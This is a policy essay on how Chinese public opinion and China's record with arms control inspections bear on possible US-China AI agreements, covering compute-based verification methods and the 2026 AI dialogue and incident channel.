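Chinese leaders have sources of information about public opinion that foreign researchers lack. Journalists at Xinhua and other state media write restricted reports, known as *neican* or "internal reference", on matters too sensitive to publish. Propaganda offices, internet regulators and the police monitor online discussion, and state media companies sell monitoring services to local governments. Official bodies also commission polls. The National Bureau of Statistics, for example, has surveyed citizens about the campaign against corruption.

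China's leaders may know more than outsiders about moderate opinion, because censors see the posts they remove from Weibo, including arguments for compromise with a rival. Foreign readers see only the posts that remain.

But the system has its own biases. Its monitors look for trouble, so they will probably send an urgent report about a thousand furious posts but none about a million indifferent citizens. Officials may play down anger that reflects badly on them, or pass on anger that helps their agency's case. An official who opposed AI inspections could send superiors a selection of hostile comments without mentioning that most people had no view. What leaders have read about public attitudes to AI agreements is secret, so we can't tell whether these biases have affected it.

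### Would officials change their advice because of a poll?

Experiments on officials in democracies give some idea of how much a poll can matter. For *Atomic responsiveness* (2025), Smetana, Sukin and colleagues surveyed 103 British members of parliament and 826 government employees in policy roles, 406 of them British and 420 American. Participants played the national security adviser to their country's leader and read a fictional intelligence memo. In one scenario, Iran had killed thousands of soldiers and civilians in a chemical attack after their leader had threatened a nuclear response. The military offered two plans, one using nuclear missiles and the other conventional ones.

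The memo also included an invented poll. Some participants read that 81% of the public supported a nuclear response, and others read that 81% opposed it. A third of the government employees saw no poll. The table shows how many said they were likely to advise using nuclear weapons.

| Group | Public opposed | Public in favour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% | 57% | 23 points |
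| UK government employees | 26% | 42% | 16 points |
| UK members of parliament | 19% | 35% | 16 points |

The result for members of parliament narrowly missed statistical significance, probably because there were only about 50 in each group. In a second scenario, where North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, the poll shifted advice by only 9 to 11 points. That difference was clear only among British government employees. Smetana and colleagues suggest that strategic demands outweigh public opinion once another country has used nuclear weapons.

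The polls in this experiment were extreme. Going from 81% against to 81% in favour raised public support by at least 62 points and moved the officials by 16 to 23 points. About 53.5% of the Chinese public prefers national to international AI rules. If the same ratio held for small changes, which the experiment doesn't show, that preference would move such officials by roughly one point compared with an evenly divided public. Real opinion on AI rules may be too balanced to influence an adviser much.

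Smetana and colleagues surveyed no Chinese officials. They compare their study with similar ones of Israeli and British legislators and American military officers, which found effects of 15 to 19 points. Unlike British and American officials, who work for politicians who must win elections, Chinese officials work for superiors who decide their promotion. They might respond less to a poll, or respond strongly to one that suggested unrest. A comparable experiment in China would need the party's permission and officials willing to answer candidly about advising Xi.

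In a third scenario, participants read that Pakistan had used nuclear weapons against Indian forces, and judged how likely India's prime minister was to prefer nuclear retaliation. When the Indian public supported retaliation, the share who thought he was likely to prefer it was 13 to 25 percentage points higher. Polls had done little to change what most of the same groups advised for their own country after a nuclear attack, so they seem to have thought foreign leaders more easily swayed by the public than their own. India is a democracy, and Smetana and colleagues note that people may expect autocrats to ignore the public. But if American negotiators assume that Chinese leaders are easily swayed too, they will give too much weight to a Chinese warning about public anger.

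## Why has China accepted inspections in some arms control agreements and refused them in others?

No treaty yet lets one state check another's AI systems, so the nearest guide to what China would accept is its record in arms control, where the terms of verification are public. China lets international inspectors into its chemical plants, but it has refused to join three-way nuclear talks with the United States and Russia, which would probably lead to demands for access to its missile bases. If public hostility to foreign inspectors explained the refusal, it should have caused trouble over the chemical plants as well.

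| Agreement | China's position | What outsiders can check | Views inside the state | Public attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Member; signed 1993, ratified 1997 | Declared military and industrial sites, and any other site if a member demands it | Not known | Little sign of any |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards | Member since 1984; safeguards agreement in force since 1989 | Civilian nuclear facilities that China offers | Nuclear industry in favour of closer ties | Little sign of any |
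| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Signed 1996, not ratified; the treaty is not in force | Signals from explosions and, once in force, suspected test sites | Weapons scientists and army experts saw high costs | Little sign of any |
| Three-way nuclear limits | Refused | Probably missiles, bases and warheads | Arms control experts have little voice | Open debate in 2020 about a larger arsenal |

### Chemical plants and civilian reactors

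The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapon and applies the same rules to every member. Governments declare their stocks, former weapons factories and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals, and international inspectors visit the declared sites. The encyclopedia article *China and weapons of mass destruction* says China reportedly declared two or three former production facilities. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on another member's territory at short notice, though none has ever done so. The host can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter, a procedure called managed access.

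The Chemical Weapons Convention makes Japan responsible for destroying the 700,000 to 2 million chemical weapons that its forces abandoned in China during the war of 1937–45. China's leaders could have cited this benefit to answer criticism for letting foreign inspectors into Chinese factories, but there is little sign that they needed to.

A foreign search did cause public anger in China in the same period. In the summer of 1993, the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of delay, China let Saudi officials search the ship in port with American advisers present. They found none of the chemicals, but the United States refused to apologise, and Chinese nationalists still cite the episode as a humiliation. China nevertheless ratified the convention four years later. The public may care less about the presence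 of foreigners than about whether China is singled out. The search followed an American accusation against China alone, whereas the convention's inspectors visit every member with relevant sites.

China's nuclear safeguards are much less intrusive. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China as one of five nuclear-weapon states, so it doesn't have to open its military sites to inspectors. Under a "voluntary offer" agreement, it gives the IAEA a list of civilian facilities, and the agency chooses which to inspect. An AI agreement on this model would let China offer commercial data centres and leave out military ones.

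Trade gave China one reason to join the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (Gallagher 2019), a University of Maryland working paper, describes how talks on nuclear cooperation with the United States led China to join the IAEA, which meant giving the agency sensitive information about nuclear exports. China's nuclear industry also wanted the government to join the treaty, because Washington required this for full cooperation. But the leadership waited until 1992, after a long debate and after Washington and Moscow had agreed to large cuts in their own arsenals.

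### Why did China accept a ban on nuclear tests?

The test ban is the strongest evidence that China will accept some limits on its military strength. It was the first legally binding constraint on China's own nuclear weapons, and it came when China was in the middle of a series of underground tests and wanted smaller warheads for mobile missiles, which are harder to destroy.

The treaty relies on a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions, for example by measuring vibrations in the ground. If a signal looks suspicious, a member can request an on-site inspection. China never disputed the need for the network or the inspections. It even wanted the network to include satellites, because it had few of its own, but the United States already had reconnaissance satellites and thought this too expensive. China wanted stricter conditions for inspections because it feared that powerful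 countries would use them to spy. The final text requires 30 of the 51 members of the executive council to approve each inspection.

China made several concessions in the last year of negotiations. It stopped demanding that the treaty exempt "peaceful" nuclear explosions and be linked to a promise by all nuclear states not to use nuclear weapons first. It also agreed that countries could use their own intelligence, such as satellite images, to justify an inspection request, although few countries had much of it. As late as autumn 1995, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston expected China to help negotiate a treaty but not to give up the tests it still needed.

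Experts from China's nuclear weapons laboratory and the People's Liberation Army thought the nuclear test ban hurt China more than the other nuclear powers. By 1996 China had conducted 46 tests, compared with 1,030 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union and Russia. With so little data, Chinese designers would find it harder to change a warhead and be confident that it worked. China's leaders signed anyway because, according to Gallagher, they judged that the larger powers were moving towards Chinese ideas about nuclear restraint, that developing countries expected China to join, and that China's arsenal could deter an attack without more tests.

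She doesn't mention Chinese public opinion as a reason for or against the decision. The mood was not friendly, since China and the United States had just been through a crisis over Taiwan in 1995–96. But the inspection clauses were technical, and few citizens would have known that the government had given anything up.

The commitment came under more strain in 1999, after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the protests that followed. Beijing suspended military exchanges with the United States and reconsidered how strong a nuclear force it needed. Later that year, the US Senate rejected the test ban treaty. China still kept its testing moratorium, according to Gallagher, and promised to ratify the treaty as soon as the United States did.

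Neither China nor the United States has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty is not in force, so nobody can yet order the on-site inspections China agreed to. Its monitoring stations already collect data, including on Chinese soil, so remote monitoring has been tested more than on-site inspection.

### Why has China refused three-way nuclear talks?

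During President Trump's first term, his officials linked the future of nuclear agreements with Russia to China's willingness to join them. The main one, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. China never took part in the treaty, which ended in February 2026.

The numerical ceiling alone can't explain China's refusal. Rust (2025), in *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, put China's deployed warheads at 24. A ceiling of 1,550 would have let it deploy almost 65 times as many. That was probably more than China wanted, but it would have had to reveal much more about its forces. Under a ceiling that preserved the existing ratio, China would also have had to accept permanent inferiority.

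Inspections would also have to go further in China than they did in Russia. New START inspectors could visit a missile base and count the warheads on a missile. China's stockpile was in the low 600s through 2024, according to an American estimate cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). Its forces probably store nearly all their warheads away from the launchers. A useful inspection would have to include the storage sites, because inspectors who visited only missile bases would find very few warheads.

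On-site inspections are riskier for a country with few missiles. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and needs 20 to survive a surprise attack in order to deter one. While their locations are secret, an attacker could destroy 60, leaving 40. If inspections reveal enough for an attacker to destroy 90, only 10 survive and deterrence fails. A country with 1,000 missiles could lose 90% of them and still have 100. Under the same inspection rules, therefore, only the larger force would still deter an attack.

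The Chinese arms control expert Wu Riqiang traces this concern to China's early nuclear history. In Rust's summary of his work, China built its bomb in response to American nuclear threats in the 1950s, and in 1964 it denounced the Partial Test Ban Treaty as a "big fraud" by countries that wanted to keep a nuclear monopoly. Since then, China has tended to treat arms control as a possible trick and to put secrecy ahead of reassuring other countries. Wu expects this to change as China's arsenal grows, because openness is less risky for a country whose nuclear force can survive an attack.

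So far there is little sign of the change he predicts. In November 2025, China published its first arms control white paper in 20 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* warned that it would disappoint readers who wanted more detail about the arsenal, but argued that greater openness might not be good news, since secrecy is part of a defensive posture that relies on surviving an attack. On this view, China's secrecy about its weapons need not mean it plans to use them first.

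### Declarations before inspections

Gallagher argues that China and the United States want different things from arms control. American negotiators have mostly sought numerical limits, detailed verification and openness about weapons. China has preferred declarations of intent, rules of conduct and self-restraint. Its 1964 pledge never to use nuclear weapons first is the best-known example. American officials have often dismissed such pledges as propaganda, because a government can abandon them at any time.

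The two countries also differ over how to build trust. In the 1990s, American officers gave their Chinese counterparts detailed briefings and invited them to sensitive sites, hoping for the same in return. They believed trust would grow out of practical cooperation. Chinese officers wanted a clear statement about the relationship first, and suspected the visits were meant to gather intelligence or show off American strength. They also thought it dangerous and embarrassing for the weaker country to reveal as much as the stronger one.

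According to Gallagher's paper, Chinese experts generally accept verification as an integral part of a treaty, but China may refuse to disclose the same information if another country asks for it as a separate gesture of openness. China might therefore refuse a request to publish the number of chips in its data centres but accept a treaty that required both sides to report theirs.

Tong Zhao, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, reviewed the public record for a Sandia National Laboratories paper, *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (2022). Elsewhere, he puts more weight on power and politics than Gallagher does. In *View From Beijing* (Zhao 2020), he describes a long-standing Chinese suspicion that strong countries impose arms control on weak ones. American threats to outspend China in an arms race reinforce this suspicion. Before serious talks, Beijing would want Washington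 to accept that each country can destroy the other, and to offer limits on weapons in which the United States leads.

Few people in Beijing argue for inspections, Zhao writes, because China's arms control experts are scattered and have little influence. Little therefore happens without the top leader's approval, and even a symbolic endorsement of arms control by Xi could start a discussion inside the system. By 2024, according to Zhao's *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Chinese officials were saying ever more clearly that China and the United States should stabilise their political relationship before dealing with nuclear weapons. That July, China suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

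In 2019 Gallagher wrote that China had not yet begun a major nuclear build-up, and she treated its small arsenal as evidence of a distinct philosophy. China has since begun a major build-up, so that part of her account is out of date. Her point about China's preferred form of agreement has held up better. *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control* (Meier and Staack, 2022) describes China as a power that now actively shapes the global security order, but the Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* finds considerable continuity across China's arms control white papers, including their rejection of arms races and "power politics".

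### Secrecy, distrust and unequal terms

A desire for secrecy is the explanation that best fits China's record. China has accepted checks on chemicals, civilian reactors and explosions, none of which would show an attacker where its missiles are, but it has refused talks that could lead to checks on the missiles themselves.

Distrust of the United States would explain this pattern almost as well, because international organisations carry out the inspections China has accepted, whereas three-way limits would probably bring in American inspectors. A 2022 agreement outside arms control helps to separate the two explanations. After years of refusing on the grounds of state secrecy, China agreed to let an American regulator inspect the accounting firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York. Without a deal, those companies faced removal from American stock exchanges. China will therefore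 sometimes accept American inspectors, at least when refusing is expensive and the files contain no military secrets.

Between 1990 and 2001, China even invited Danny Stillman, who ran the technical intelligence division at the American nuclear weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, to its most secret nuclear weapons facilities at least ten times, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game*. He spoke to scientists and looked at equipment. Stillman lacked the rights of a treaty inspector, so China could choose what he saw and end the visits whenever it liked. It may also have wanted Washington to know how capable its weapons were.

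Unequal obligations alone explain less about China's decisions. China signed the test ban even though it disadvantaged China more than its rivals. Its leaders seem to have accepted unequal effects when the rules were the same for everyone and the larger powers were also giving something up.

Public opinion adds little to these explanations. The foreign visits that might have caused the most outrage happened out of public view, and the agreements China joined openly caused no known backlash. Leaders may still have worried about one, and China's secrecy about its weapons keeps citizens from learning what a concession would involve. But the clearest case in Gallagher of domestic politics wrecking a commitment comes from the United States, where the Senate rejected the test ban and President George W. Bush left the treaty limiting missile defences. Chinese officials learned from this that a democracy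 could be an unreliable partner.

### Did popular support produce a larger arsenal?

In May 2020 Hu Xijin, then editor of the *Global Times*, wrote on social media that China should increase its nuclear stockpile to 1,000 warheads and have at least 100 DF-41 missiles, which can reach the American mainland. The *South China Morning Post* reported that his post won wide support on Weibo. Zhao's *No Magic in Nuclear Buildup* (2020) noted that the proposal had caused a stir in China and abroad. It was part of the open debate that Zhao blamed for hardening public opinion.

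American officials now expect China to exceed Hu's figure of 1,000 warheads by 2030, but the timing doesn't suggest that he or his followers caused the build-up. In May 2019, a year before his post, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency forecast that China would at least double its stockpile within a decade. Hu edited a party-owned newspaper, and he may have been preparing the public for a policy the leadership already favoured, or guessing what the leadership would do.

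Zhao's later work also suggests that public opinion was not the main influence on China's nuclear policy. *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao 2026) reviews three books on China's nuclear history and argues that its restraint was partly a myth. According to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, a summary of the essay, he attributes the build-up largely to a belief that China's apparent weakness was encouraging American assertiveness. The wider aim was to undermine American confidence in its own dominance. He also notes that many top Chinese officials and experts don't know the government's nuclear strategy, which makes it unlikely that public opinion shaped it.

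China paraded new nuclear missiles through Beijing in September 2025, which encourages national pride, but it doesn't publish the size of its stockpile. If public demand were driving the nuclear build-up, the government would have good reason to announce the number.

Popular enthusiasm could still matter later. Leaders who wanted to cap the arsenal would have to explain why China was giving up weapons it had shown off on television. This has not happened, because the leadership and the nationalists have both wanted more weapons. Leaders would face the same problem with AI if they agreed to limit Chinese models after state media had spent several years celebrating them as proof of national strength.

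### How could states verify an AI agreement?

Many proposals for verifying limits on AI begin with computing power, because training the most powerful models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips that are expensive and difficult to make. The amount of computation in a training run is roughly

number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × number of seconds

Suppose an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% of capacity, would reach the limit in about 29 days. Inspectors who knew how many chips it had could work out how often to check. But they would also have to look for undeclared chips, since a hidden stock of 30,000 could reach the limit in about 96 days.

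**Declarations of computing capacity** would list the number, type and location of chips. They would resemble the declarations China makes about chemicals and civilian nuclear material. But American export controls create a new problem, because an honest Chinese declaration might reveal chips that companies had obtained despite the controls. It could also show how far behind China is, and leaders who think weakness invites pressure would be reluctant to reveal that.

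**Chip tracking** would follow each chip from the factory to its owner. Inspectors could keep accounts much as the IAEA does for nuclear material. If a company declared 100,000 chips, bought 20,000 and scrapped 5,000, it should have 115,000. If inspectors counted 109,000, they would ask what happened to the other 6,000. Timing a chip's replies to a trusted server could also help to show where the chip is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

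**Data centre inspection** would let inspectors count chips and check their serial numbers. They could also examine records of past training runs and repeat small parts of those runs to check whether the operator had described them truthfully. Examining the computation more closely would increase the risk that inspectors learn how a Chinese model works. Managed access could reduce this risk by hiding the model's code and parameters from them.

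Remote monitoring could use cameras, tamper-proof seals, and meters on power supplies and network connections. Satellites can already find large data centres without China's consent, by their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. But satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or running a shopping app.

The analogy with the test ban has a serious weakness. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, so distant stations can do most of the monitoring and inspectors are a last resort. A training run sends out no comparable signal. Checking limits on AI would have to rely more on equipment or people inside the data centre, which China has less experience of accepting.

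| AI check | Closest check China has accepted | Chance of becoming a public sovereignty issue |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of capacity | Reports on chemicals and civilian nuclear material | Low, unless they expose smuggled chips |
| Chip tracking | Accounting for civilian nuclear material | High if American technology reports a chip's location |
| Scheduled inspections | Visits to chemical plants and civilian reactors | Moderate; higher for American inspectors or military sites |
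| Inspections after an accusation | Challenge inspections, which no state has yet demanded | Very high |
| Remote monitoring | Stations that detect nuclear tests | Low from outside; higher for foreign devices inside a data centre |

The last column is a judgement based on past disputes, since no survey has compared Chinese citizens' views of these methods. Chip tracking has already caused a public dispute. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed that exported chips be able to report their location, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the American chip company Nvidia to answer claims that its H20 chips contained "backdoors". State media took up the complaint. A tracking system that both countries designed, or that used Chinese components in Chinese data centres, would be easier to defend than one the United States imposed through its exports.

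Scheduled visits by an international body would be the easiest inspections to present as normal, particularly if Chinese inspectors were visiting American data centres at the same time. An inspection after an American accusation would look much more like the search of the *Yinhe*, and if the inspectors found nothing, the public would have a new grievance. Negotiators could require a vote by other countries before such an inspection, as the test ban does. But the vote would have to be quick, because the data centre in the example could break the limit in only 29 days.

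## Does China's conduct in AI negotiations follow its public's views?

China has made international promises about AI since 2023, and in 2026 it agreed to its first standing AI arrangement with the United States. None of these promises limits what Chinese companies or the army may build, and none lets foreigners check anything. If public opinion had shaped these promises, signs of it should appear in their timing, wording or official explanations.

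### What China has proposed, signed and declined

| Date | Text or proposal | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action on military AI, The Hague | Signed |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Proposed |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI | Signed |
| May 2024 | Ministerial statement on AI safety, Seoul | Attended, did not sign |
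| September 2024 | Blueprint for action on military AI, Seoul | Attended, did not sign |
| November 2024 | Statement with the United States on human control of nuclear weapons | Agreed |
| July 2025 | World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed |
| February 2026 | Declaration on military AI, A Coruña | Attended, did not sign |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel with the United States | Agreed |

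Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative combines safety principles with complaints about American policy. It supports keeping AI under human control, testing AI systems, and grading them by risk. It also claims that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and opposes exclusive groups and "technological monopolies" that disrupt the supply chain, a fairly clear reference to chip controls. It backs talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

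Two weeks later China joined the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The next day a smaller group, mostly American allies, backed government testing of new models. China was not among them, but it may not have refused, since a British minister had said beforehand that some sessions might be only for like-minded countries. Its decision in Seoul six months later is more informative. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed there to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks. China took part but did not sign the text, which was closer to an agreed testing rule than any other it has declined.

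The military texts come from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. China signed the first text but declined the second and third. The second, the Seoul blueprint, called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months after China declined it, Xi accepted the same principle in his meeting with President Biden. Chinese opinion could hardly have reversed in two months on a subject that few citizens had heard of. China must have objected to something else in the blueprint, or preferred to make the promise directly to the United States rather than at a summit run by American allies.

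In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in the city. China presents it as a way to share technology with developing countries and align national rules. By July 2026, China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

### The dialogue and incident channel of 2026

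The agreement with the United States took shape in three stages. During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed to a formal dialogue between their governments on AI, which a Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed a few days later (South China Morning Post, 2026). The subject had a low profile at the time. Neither government's summary of the summit explicitly mentioned their technology competition, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

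Officials then held a first AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry announced the dialogue on 24 September and said it fell under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, says Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks.

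The third stage was Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. Both governments then published short accounts of what they had agreed. The table compares the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese version in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| Point | White House | China |
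|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which it said both leaders had agreed to use | Artificial intelligence |
| Dialogue | Established, to discuss risks and benefits | Agreed, to discuss risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A communication channel |
| Limits, inspections or testing duties | None | None |

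The main difference is in what each side calls the technology. Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the name super intelligence. China's Foreign Ministry replied that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, but did not say whether Xi had agreed, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. A Chinese announcement that adopted Trump's term might have looked like a concession to a rival, which is the objection most likely to arise over a declaration. But officials also had a bureaucratic reason to keep the old term, because Chinese policy documents have their own vocabulary for AI. They gave up nothing by keeping it, so even if they had the public in mind, the choice would be weak evidence that public opinion constrains them.

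The two versions are nearly identical in substance and leave out the same things. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. It also includes an example from the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government would have an obvious way to assure the other that the break-in was not a deliberate attack.

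The visit produced less on nuclear weapons. Trump "advocated for trilateral arms control negotiations" with Russia and China, according to the White House text in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The text records no Chinese agreement to them. China was therefore willing to create a new channel on AI, while its position on nuclear limits apparently did not change.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

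Chinese officials publicly welcomed the AI dialogue with the United States. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it an "important pathway" for global AI governance, while repeating that the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further and proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Such rules would go beyond a hotline, but he did not say what they should require.

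The most detailed Chinese agenda came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told it that time had been very short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggested three:

- a common scale for grading AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control;
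- rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and with what information;
- a wider framework that gives China a full part in AI discussions and hears more countries.

On the second point, Yuyuan Tantian wanted consequences for a side that failed to report. That would bring a voluntary channel closer to an enforceable duty, and China would have to admit failures to a competitor. The account still made the suggestion in Chinese on Weibo, where nationalists could easily have attacked it. Officials who feared public anger about the channel would more likely have kept such details quiet, though the post may have tested the public's reaction before the leadership committed itself.

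The government was less open about the arrangements. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. Trade officials were leading the talks, so she may have been leaving the answer to their ministry rather than trying to hide the meeting from Chinese citizens.

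Bessent gave the fullest American account on 10 November, in a speech in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and said they had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against "illusions" about their differences. He had earlier named uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible subjects for discussion. Exchanging practices would approach the third level of commitment, agreed testing or reporting rules, but would not reach it, because each government could describe its methods without adopting a common testing standard or sharing results.

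Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*, a Bulgarian account of the meeting, Xi repeated his call for human control of AI, while Trump wanted more cooperation in agriculture, energy and AI. Trump told APEC leaders the same day that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

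The two governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, again under the trade mechanism, according to UDN. The latest accounts used here date from 24 November, so they don't show whether the round took place or what it produced. By then, the dialogue had led to a promise of an incident channel but no public definition of an incident.

### How do these decisions compare with the polls?

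The student survey on AI dates from April 2024 and the larger surveys came later, so none of them could have informed China's 2023 decisions. The table pairs the later decisions with the closest evidence on public opinion.

| Decision | Closest evidence on opinion | Did policy match it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Most students at two Beijing universities doubted AI would be safe without cooperation with the United States | Yes, loosely |
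| Proposal for a cooperation organisation, July 2025 | 77% wanted China more willing to decide global problems within the United Nations | Yes, loosely |
| Refusal of the military AI declaration, February 2026 | Respondents preferred national to international rules on military AI | Yes |
| Calls for United Nations-led AI governance, 2025–26 | Respondents slightly preferred national to international AI rules | No |
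| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | 61% favoured friendly cooperation with the United States, with limits on its power where appropriate | Yes, loosely |

Four of the five match, but most of these matches are weak evidence that the government responds to public opinion, because almost any moderate policy would fit a public that wants both cooperation with the United States and limits on its power. No survey in the table included a question about an incident channel, a cooperation organisation based in Shanghai or human control of nuclear weapons.

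China's refusal of the declaration in A Coruña is the closest match to its public's views, because the poll and the decision both concerned military AI and came only two months apart. But the United States also declined the declaration, and Americans in the same experiment had no clear preference between national and international rules on military AI. Both countries have large armed forces and the strongest AI industries. This is a simpler explanation than Chinese public opinion, which could account for only one of the refusals.

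Few citizens also seem to have been judging their leaders on AI diplomacy. In the 2025 Tsinghua survey, few respondents saw technology as the main issue in relations with the United States. The public may have paid more attention to AI diplomacy in 2026, after the incidents with American AI agents, but nobody seems to have surveyed Chinese citizens about the September agreement. Daily search figures from Baidu could show whether they noticed it.

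China's leaders did not cite public opinion when they explained these decisions. Xi spoke of capability and responsibility, Wang of common security, and Guo of benefits for humanity. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) quotes Wang on the principles behind the new relationship with the United States, which are respect, fairness and reciprocity. His account covers sovereignty, equality and each side's "core interests" but not citizens' feelings. The Foreign Ministry did cite citizens' feelings that autumn, over a footballer's alleged joke about Mao. Officials might have cited public opinion on AI in private, but they had little need to, because the Americans were not asking them for a painful concession.

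In the summer, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. Citizens who believe this can see the talks as an American request to a stronger China, and are unlikely to see them as a retreat. If the leadership were worried about a nationalist reaction, this message would be an easy way to prevent one. It would also be an easy way to earn some credit for a decision the leadership had made for other reasons.

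### National rules at home, United Nations rules abroad

The clearest gap between opinion and policy is over who should make the rules. Chinese respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment slightly preferred national AI regulation, while their government calls for the United Nations to play a central role. If leaders followed the public, they would presumably talk less about global rules.

This gap is much smaller when judged by what Beijing has proposed. In calling for United Nations governance, it has so far asked for principles, technical help for poorer countries and a place in the discussion. Chinese regulators still make the rules that bind Chinese companies, so respondents who wanted rules made by their own government already have them, and Beijing's support for the United Nations does not take them away. The Global AI Governance Initiative calls for both a new institution and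 respect for national sovereignty.

Chinese respondents also seemed willing to accept international rules as a second choice, so China's leaders have little reason to fear a public backlash against language about global governance.

Still, the gap suggests that Chinese citizens do not simply repeat the official line on AI. The government had promoted global AI governance for more than two years before the experiment, yet respondents leaned towards national rules. They may have been judging by how China regulates AI rather than by its speeches, or have noticed the official emphasis on sovereignty.

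If the United Nations proposed a body that could order tests of Chinese models, the public's preference for national rules would be harder to reconcile with the government's position. China would have to choose between its diplomacy and its control over its own companies, and that choice would be better evidence of whether it follows public opinion than its present speeches are. So far no other power has proposed such a body to China, and Trump has opposed global AI rules altogether.

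### Why has China not accepted binding limits?

Washington has not publicly offered China a binding limit on AI, so China has not had to refuse one. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. In terms of Putnam's two-level game, the American side would not go beyond a channel and an exchange of methods, so the talks did not show how much further domestic politics would let China's leaders go. The only evidence of their caution is that they have not proposed going further themselves. Five things other than public opinion could explain that.

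If China fears being locked in behind the United States, it would oppose some limits and favour others. As an invented example, suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power for training AI and China has 20. A freeze would preserve the five-to-one American lead. An equal ceiling of 50 would force the United States to give up half its capacity and let China more than double its own. A ceiling of 200 would affect neither country today, but if both doubled their capacity every year, the United States would reach it in one year and China in a little over three.

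This fear gives China a good reason to reject a freeze. Wang's rejection of "unilateral absolute advantage" is consistent with this fear, as is the hostile response in state media when American executives called for a slowdown. But if China were mainly afraid of falling behind, we might expect it to propose an equal ceiling, and it has not. Perhaps its leaders expect the Americans to refuse, or believe that China will overtake them and that a ceiling would then hold China back.

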